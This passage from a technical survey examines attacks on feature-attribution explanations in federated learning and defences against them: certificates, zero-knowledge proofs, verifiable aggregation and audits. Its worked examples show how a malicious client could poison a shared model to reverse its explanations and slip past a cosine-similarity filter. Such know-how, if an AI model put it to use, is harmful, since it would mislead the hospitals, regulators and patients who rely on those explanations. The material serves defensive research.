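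Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, designed a penalty that covers changed weights too:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha \sum_i \big(v_i^{U} - v_i^{L}\big)$$

$v_i^{U}$ and $v_i^{L}$ are upper and lower limits on the gradient for feature $i$, over every input within $\epsilon$ of the training example and every setting of the weights within a fraction $\gamma$ of their current values. The method finds these limits by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers, which takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes.

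If the explanation is the gradient of the output, the sum for a linear model with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ is $2\gamma(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. It is $2\gamma$ for both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $18\gamma$ for $(-4, 5)$. The penalty would therefore discourage the extreme model but would not stop an attacker from reversing the ranking of the two features. A penalty on changed inputs alone would be zero for all three models.

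Clients could compute these penalties on their own data, so the method fits federated training. A malicious client would leave the penalty out, but the honest clients' penalties would still influence the global model every round, much like weight decay. However, an average of models with stable attributions is not guaranteed to have stable attributions.

### Certified bounds

The defences above make known attacks harder. A *certificate* goes further and proves that no attack of a given size can succeed. The most recent ones for attributions are by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, and by Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, although the second has no numerical radius. Here is how they compare with the earlier bounds:

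| Bound | What it limits | Changes covered | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anani and colleagues | Whether a pixel stays in the top K% | Input, up to a distance of 0.10 | 100 heatmaps per image |
| Myana and colleagues | Distance between attributions | Input, very small changes | Usually impossible to compute for deep networks |
| Wang and Kong | Angle between smoothed attributions | Input, up to a chosen distance | Heavy smoothing |
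| Lin and colleagues | Distance between Shapley values | Input or model outputs, any size | Very loose |
| Wicker and colleagues | Range of each gradient | Input or weights, up to 2.5% per weight in tests | Special training, some accuracy |

Anani's method works with any attribution method. It adds random noise to an image 100 times and records which pixels rank in the top K% each time. If a pixel reliably gets the same result more than 75% of the time, the method certifies that result for the smoothed heatmap with 99.9% confidence; otherwise it abstains. The certificate covers changes to the image up to a radius of $0.15 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.10$, where 0.15 is the noise level, 0.75 is the threshold and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a change of that size alters each value by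 less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 256.

In a comparison of 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, the best combination of robustness, localization and faithfulness came from LRP and RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. At the level of input pixels, the certification method could certify almost nothing for plain gradients or integrated gradients. Some of the most robust heatmaps were uninformative. At the last layer of a ResNet-18, for example, plain gradients formed a nearly constant grid that located objects no better than chance.

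The model stays fixed, so such a certificate can apply to a false heatmap as well as a true one. If a poisoned model's heatmaps always highlighted the frame of the picture, they might be very easy to certify. A client could run the method on its own images but would learn only that small changes to those images do not affect the heatmap.

Wang and Kong average the attribution over random points within a distance $r$ of the input. If an attacker moves the input by at most $\epsilon$, the cosine of the angle between the old and new smoothed attributions is at least

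$$T = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + M^2 (V_U/V_S)^2}}$$

where $h$ is the smoothed attribution, $M$ is the greatest length the unsmoothed attribution can have, $V_S$ is the volume of the ball of sampled points, and $V_U$ is the volume that belongs to only one of the old and new balls. In many dimensions, two balls barely overlap unless $r$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. For 784 pixels, even with $r = 28\epsilon$, the guaranteed cosine is at most about 0.79.

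Myana's team changed integrated gradients itself. At each step along the path, they divide the change in the model's output among the features according to

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the shares more equal. If an attacker moves the input by a small amount $\eta$, the attribution changes by at most about

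$$\Big(L_f + \tfrac12 L_g |\Gamma| + \frac{L_f^2 L_g |\Gamma|}{2\tau}\Big)\|\eta\|$$

$L_f$ and $L_g$ limit how fast the output and its gradient can change, and $|\Gamma|$ is the length of the path. Raising $\tau$ shrinks only the last term, and raising it too far makes all the features look equally important. On ImageNet and a set of pet photographs, the method was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method on average, and it performed about as well as the best alternatives on deletion and insertion tests.

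It does not protect against changed weights. With the team's usual setting of $\tau = 3$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the record $(3, 3)$ gets scores of about $(1.75, 1.25)$ from $f$ and $(0.14, 2.86)$ from $g$, so the ranking still flips.

Wicker's certificate is the only one in the table that directly covers changed weights. For many of the small test images of skin conditions and chest X-rays, it proved that changing each weight by up to 2.5% could not move the gradient explanation to any of 20 chosen patterns in the corners. Only networks trained with the penalty got useful certificates, and their accuracy was 5% lower on the skin images and 3% lower on the X-rays. The team found no loss of accuracy on two financial datasets.

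A range of 2.5% is small for federated training. In the example with ten clients, the attacker's first clipped update moves the weights from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.93, 0.07)$. The first weight changes by 7%, and the second starts at zero, so the certificate would not cover any change in it. The server could force each round's update to stay within 2.5%, but a weight could still double in 28 rounds. A tighter limit on the total change would interfere with honest training. The server would also need inputs to certify explanations, although clients could certify those for their own patients.

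Certificates for small changes to a model's weights do not extend to retraining either. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to a person's data that would reverse a decision. One method certified its explanations only for small weight changes, yet between 97.9% and 99.2% of retrained models also agreed with them. That agreement depended on how the team retrained the models, and a different way of retraining could have invalidated many of the same explanations without contradicting the certificate.

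None of the bounds in the table covers poisoned training data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the effect of changing a limited number of training records and labels, for models trained by gradient descent. Its proofs allow for any attack goal, so they may extend to attributions. But they assume the attacker changes only the data, while a malicious client can also alter its update directly.

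## What guarantees would be needed

Suppose a hospital receives a prediction with an attribution that gives most of the credit to the tumour. To trust the attribution, it needs five separate claims to be true:

- **Right model.** The explanation comes from the same weights $w$ as the prediction, and the federation's agreed aggregation rule produced those weights.
- **Right method.** The explanation is $e = E(w, x; r)$, where $E$ is the agreed method with the agreed settings and $r$ stands for random numbers that the explainer did not choose.
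- **Right data.** The input $x$ is the patient's real record. If a report averages over many records, they are all real and none is missing.
- **Bounded influence.** Whatever $m$ malicious clients send, the average distance between the attributions with and without their attack is at most a stated $\varepsilon$: $\mathbb{E}_x[D(A(\tilde w_T, x), A(w_T, x))] \le \varepsilon$.
- **Faithfulness.** If the explanation ranks one feature above another, changing the higher-ranked feature alters the output more, on average, over an agreed set of inputs.

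Cryptographic proofs suit the claims about the model, the method and the data, because those are mostly about whether somebody did a computation correctly. The other two claims are about how a model behaves and are much harder to establish.

### Proving that an explanation is correct

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed a system for a company, such as a bank, that has to explain its decisions but wants to keep its model secret. It uses two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope: it hides the weights, but the bank cannot swap them for others later. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement about hidden values is true without revealing the values. The explanations come from LIME, and the protocol goes like this:

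1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights and commits to a random number $r_p$. The network's architecture is public.
2. A customer sends their record $x$ and another random number, $r_v$.
3. The bank feeds $r_p + r_v$ into a hash function to generate the random samples around $x$ that LIME needs. Since neither side controls the sum, the bank cannot try different samples until it likes the explanation.
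4. The bank runs its model on $x$ and on every sample.
5. It fits a linear model to the results, with a penalty on large coefficients. The few largest coefficients are the explanation.
6. It sends the customer the prediction, the explanation and a proof that it did all this correctly with the committed weights.
7. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

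Proving every calculation in step 5 would be slow, so the bank proves only that its solution is close to the best possible one. The fitting problem has a companion problem whose value cannot exceed the minimum error. If the bank's solution has an error of 5.02 and the companion value is 5.00, the bank's error is at most 0.02 above the minimum. This limits the error but not the coefficients directly, so a bank might still be able to swap two features with nearly equal scores.

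With 300 samples per explanation, a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 KB. A variant that first looks for the nearest decision boundary took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the equivalent standard version. Rounding the weights to four decimal places, which the proof software required, reduced accuracy by about 1%.

These networks had only two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights. MobileNet, one of the networks in the recolouring attack, has millions of weights. Classifying one photograph with it takes hundreds of millions of multiplications, over a thousand times as many as all 300 of ExpProof's predictions together. ExpProof's timings don't show how long a proof for a Grad-CAM heatmap would take.

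Clients in an ordinary federation already have the global model, so they can explain their own records without any proof. ExpProof would be more useful to a patient or a regulator who does not have the weights.

By contrast, a server that receives explanation reports knows the model but not the data, so it would need a proof about records it cannot see. Such a proof could replace CHECK, which has to reconstruct a patient's record to test an explanation. But a client can compute a correct explanation of an invented patient, so somebody else would have to vouch for the records to establish the right-data claim. For example, a scanner could digitally sign each image. The client would also have to commit to all its records in advance, so that it could not leave out inconvenient ones.

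### A valid proof of a poisoned explanation

In the duplicated-temperature example, one malicious client among ten moved the global weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ in 15 rounds without changing any prediction on real data. Suppose the federation now publishes a commitment to the final weights and uses ExpProof to explain them.

A patient with the record $(3, 3)$ asks for an explanation. The model predicts 3, as it would have without the attack. LIME varies the two temperatures independently, so it finds a slope of about 0 for $x_1$ and about 1 for $x_2$. The server gives a valid proof that it used the committed weights and ran LIME correctly on the patient's real record, but the explanation is still the one the attacker wanted.

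The poisoned model does use $x_2$, so this explanation can also be faithful. The missing guarantee is a bound on each client's influence, because one client reversed the ranking.

The bank that disguised its loan model lacks a different guarantee. No client attacked it, and it could prove that it had explained the right model correctly. But its explanation ranks income far above gender, although gender matters far more among realistic applicants. The table matches each attack with the claim that would rule it out:

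| Attack | Claim that rules it out |
| --- | --- |
| The server explains a different model from the one that made the prediction | Right model |
| The server leaves out some clients' updates | Right model |
| The explainer retries random samples until the result looks good | Right method |
| A client makes up the scores in its explanation report | Right method |
| A client computes its report on invented or hand-picked records | Right data |
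| A client poisons the model in small steps | Bounded influence |
| A client trains on recoloured images | Bounded influence |
| A bank hides its use of gender behind income and taxes | Faithfulness, tested on realistic applicants |

### Proofs of training

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot stop someone from training a model to give innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof that the training was done correctly. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) lists several systems for this, including Kaizen, which proves many steps of gradient descent and combines the proofs recursively.

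In a federation, a client would commit to its data and prove that the agreed training procedure produces its update from them. But the malicious client in the temperature example can follow that procedure exactly while training on its two invented records, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If it changes their labels from 0 and 1 to $-9$ and 10, training to convergence gives the weights $(-9, 10)$. The resulting update is $(-10, 10)$, the same one an attacker would send to finish in one round. So a proof of training would not even stop boosting unless it also limited the data or the size of the update.

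Riya's attackers also trained normally, on recoloured photographs. If cameras signed their images, a client could not pass off a recoloured photograph as an original. However, many honest clients recolour images as data augmentation, so the training rules would have to forbid this or specify exactly which changes are allowed.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar gap for accuracy in audits where a company proves facts about a secret model. A company that knew the audit data in advance could choose its training data so that honest training produced a misleading model. In one case the model was over 99% accurate in the audit and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source. The proofs were valid, and standard statistical tests often failed to distinguish the training data from the audit data. The researchers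 judged six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable.

The company in these experiments controlled all the training data, while a malicious client controls only its own. But in both cases, a proof of training does not show whether anyone chose the data to mislead.

### Proving that the server combined the updates correctly

The right-model claim also depends on the server, which could ignore some clients or publish a different model. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol that lets anyone check the server's work.

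Each client publishes a commitment to every weight it sends. Combining a commitment to 2 with a commitment to 3 gives a commitment to 5, so anyone can compute a commitment to the clients' total without seeing their weights. The server uses cosine similarity to compare the direction of each client's weights with the direction of the total. It drops clients whose similarity is below a threshold, averages the others' weights, and proves that it did each step correctly.

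The team chose this filter because proving a median takes a lot of computation. The server would have to sort the clients' values separately for every parameter and prove each comparison without revealing its result.

At the sizes tested, generating and checking the proofs took minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. Both the time and the proof size grow with the number of clients times the number of parameters. Across six attacks and three datasets, accuracy was on average 2.7 points below that of an unattacked model. The drop was 2.8 points with a median and 1.8 points with the team's earlier filter, for which proofs are impractical.

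None of the six attacks was designed to change attributions, but the temperature example shows how such an attack could pass the filter. Suppose the honest clients send back the current weights, and the threshold is 0.903, as in the team's timing tests. If the attacker starts with the largest update that clipping allowed, it sends weights of about $(0.29, 0.71)$. Its similarity is 0.47, so the server drops it. If it instead keeps its weights only 25 degrees ahead of everyone else's and makes them sum to 1, its similarity is 0.92 and it passes every time. The ranking of the two features then flips in round 21, even though the server can prove that it applied the filter correctly throughout.

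Setting the threshold at the clients' average similarity, which the protocol allows, would catch this attacker. But it could also exclude up to half of the clients when all of them are honest.

The proof also hides which clients the server dropped, even from those clients. This makes it harder for an attacker to learn how much it can manipulate before the server drops it, but an honest hospital with unusual patients might never find out that it had been dropped.

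### Hiding messages while checking them

In Lesaignoux's protocol, the server still sees every client's update. Secure aggregation hides the updates, but it cannot prevent clients from sending malformed or malicious ones (*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, 2026). Clients can add zero-knowledge proofs that their hidden updates obey certain rules, such as a size limit.

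*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the faster protocols of this kind. Each client encrypts its update and proves that the encryption is correct and the update is within the size limits. The server discards clients with invalid proofs and adds up the remaining encrypted updates. A committee of clients then helps the server decrypt the total, but no individual update.

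They compare it with three similar protocols:

| Protocol | Rounds of messages | If a client cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoFL | 6 | The server has to stop |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | The server has to stop |
| ACORN-robust | 9 to 13, for 1,000 clients | The server removes the client and continues |
| Armadillo | 3 | The server removes the client and continues |

All four check only the size of an update. An older protocol, EIFFeL, can check any agreed rule, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients.

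In simulations with 1,000 clients, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Most of the difference is time spent waiting for slow clients in each round. Armadillo clients needed about 1 second of computing for an update of 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for one of 16,000, the largest size tested, but a MobileNet update is far larger than that.

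Explanation reports are smaller. In xFedAlign, a report on MNIST has 784 scores for each of ten digits, or 7,840 numbers, which would take an Armadillo client about 7.5 seconds. The server would get only the sum of the reports, so it could not take the median that Wasif and colleagues rely on. But if each client also proved that its scores were non-negative and summed to 1, a single dishonest client could shift the mean only by a limited amount.

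Such a system would suit phones better than hospitals. Armadillo's decryption committee had 512 members in the tests, and its encryption settings require more than 255, so a federation of eight hospitals could not use the system as designed. Armadillo's privacy guarantee also assumes that the server follows the protocol. Lesaignoux's protocol protects against a dishonest server but does not hide the updates from it.

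Secure hardware offers another way around the conflict. A *trusted execution environment* is part of a processor that runs a program out of the computer owner's reach and can attest which program is running. A server could decrypt every update and take the median inside this environment without its operator seeing the individual values. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite SEAR as a federated system that uses such hardware. The clients then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and need some assurance that secrets do not leak through side channels, such as the timing of the computation.

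Hardware can also ensure that a client runs the approved training and explanation software. Like a proof, this does not guarantee that the client's records are real, because the approved software will also process invented ones.

### Limiting how far clients can move an explanation

A size limit is a step towards bounded influence. Suppose each update has a length of at most $B$, and $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious. If the honest clients' updates neither reinforce nor undo the attack, the malicious clients can move the weights by at most $TmB/n$ in $T$ rounds. If attributions also change by at most $L$ times the change in the weights, then

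$$\text{change in attribution} \le L\,\frac{TmB}{n}$$

In the temperature example, the gradient equals the weights, so $L$ is 1. With one attacker among ten clients and a limit of $B = 1$, the bound is 0.1 per round. The ranking flips once the weights have moved by about 0.71, so the bound guarantees the original ranking for seven rounds. In the worked example, it flipped in round 8. To guarantee the ranking for 1,000 rounds, $B$ would have to be about 0.007, which would also slow honest training.

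Real networks violate both assumptions. An early change in the weights can send the honest clients' later training in a different direction, so its effect can grow. $L$ can also be very large, because a small ripple in a model's output can change its gradient a lot.

Existing certificates cover only small changes to the weights or poisoned data without tampered updates. A full guarantee would have to cover the effects of a limited number of arbitrary updates through every round of training and then through the attribution method. None of the methods described here does that for a deep network.

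### What an outsider can learn from explanations

An outside auditor often sees only inputs, predictions and explanations. Suppose a company uses the temperature model $g = -4x_1 + 5x_2$ but gives every customer the explanation $(1, 0)$, which is the correct explanation for $f = x_1$. The auditor sees the same data that an honest company using $f$ would have shown, because $f$ and $g$ give identical predictions on every real record. No statistical test can distinguish the two companies, however many records the auditor collects. A proof like ExpProof's would expose this company, since $(1, 0)$ is not a correct explanation of $g$.

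Even when a false explanation does conflict with the predictions, an auditor may need a huge amount of data to notice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat an explanation of a yes/no classifier $f$ at $x$ as a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should imitate $f$ there. The explanation's error is

$$\Pr_{x'}\big[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\big]$$

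where $x'$ is a random record from the data. The auditor wants to know what share of explanations have an error above some tolerance. It can check an explanation only against other records that fall in the same region.

Let $\lambda$ be the smallest share of the data that any region contains, and let $\epsilon$ be the required precision. The main theorem states that for every auditor with fewer than roughly $1/(\epsilon\lambda)$ records, there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. (This leaves out a constant and a small correction to the power of $\lambda$.) A second theorem gives an auditing method for which a number of records proportional to $1/\lambda$ is enough when the precision is fixed.

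The regions can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. If a linear classifier inside a ball is used to explain any point on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. With 20 features, that is less than one record in a billion.

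These results do not rule out every audit. The main theorem describes a worst case, and explanations with large regions are much easier to check. The theorems do not cover Shapley values because these have no region or local classifier. The researchers expect that an auditor with access to the model might do better. Clients in a federation have that access, although they may still struggle to find realistic records inside a tiny region.

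A low error would not prove that an explanation is honest either. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) looked for simple models that closely imitate an unfair model but appear fairer. For several types of model, they found logistic regression explanations that had less than half of the original's unfairness but still agreed with it on more than 92% of people in census data, 96% in bank marketing data, 90% in credit card data and 81% in criminal justice data. These misleading explanations worked about as well on people whose data the team had not used to build them.

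Agreement is a weak check because an explanation model can hide much of a disparity by disagreeing with the original model on only a few cases. Suppose a bank approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. An explanation model that also approves 50 of the women the bank rejected, but otherwise makes the same decisions, halves the gap and still agrees with the bank on 95% of applicants. In xFedAlign, each client explains the global model through a simpler model that imitates it, so a dishonest client could exploit the same weakness.

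Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude from such results that explanations computed after training can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They argue that whether it does depends on what would happen if somebody changed an input, which observed data cannot reveal without assumptions about cause and effect. The temperature models support that argument. But the survey overstates a theorem by Anders and colleagues, which it describes as proving that no such method satisfying standard axioms can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. The theorem covers only particular gradient-based methods, and Anders and colleagues also propose a projection that makes the disguised loan model's use of gender visible again.

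### Testing a fixed model on fresh data

An auditor with more access can test the model's behaviour directly. Luck and colleagues propose a sequence that prevents a company from preparing for the test. The company first commits to its model, then the auditor draws a fresh random sample, and the company proves how the committed model performs on it.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and accepts the model if its error rate on $n$ fresh records is at most $t + \delta$. The chance of accepting a model whose true error rate is above $t + 2\delta$ is then at most $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$, apart from the tiny chance that someone breaks the cryptography. For 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.02$, this bound is less than 0.001.

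The same procedure could prove how many of the committed model's decisions change when the recorded gender of 10,000 fresh loan applicants is switched. With $t = 0.01$, the auditor would accept changes in up to 3% of the decisions and could be confident that the true share was no more than 5%. This test doesn't rely on an attribution, but it covers only people like those in the sample.

A federation would have to find fresh records that no malicious client had supplied. Records from patients who arrive after the commitment would be a natural choice, provided the hospitals testing those patients are honest. Further training changes the model, so it would require a new commitment and a new test.

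*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) also checks attributions against behaviour, but for scores that rate training examples instead of input features. Its auditor verifies how well the scores predict what the model would do if trained on different subsets of the data. The number of retrainings the auditor needs does not grow with the dataset, and the guarantee holds even if the developer cheats and has unlimited computing power. In a federation, each retraining would need help from the clients, including any malicious ones.

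### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require any of the five claims in the form given here. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, with measures against poisoned data and models where appropriate. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers credit scoring, for example, but not systems classed as high-risk only because they are medical devices, as many hospital image classifiers are. Neither article mentions feature attributions, cryptographic proofs or a limit on how far one participant may shift an explanation. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025,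 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so whether the rules apply to credit scoring in December 2026 depends on whether the postponement has become law.
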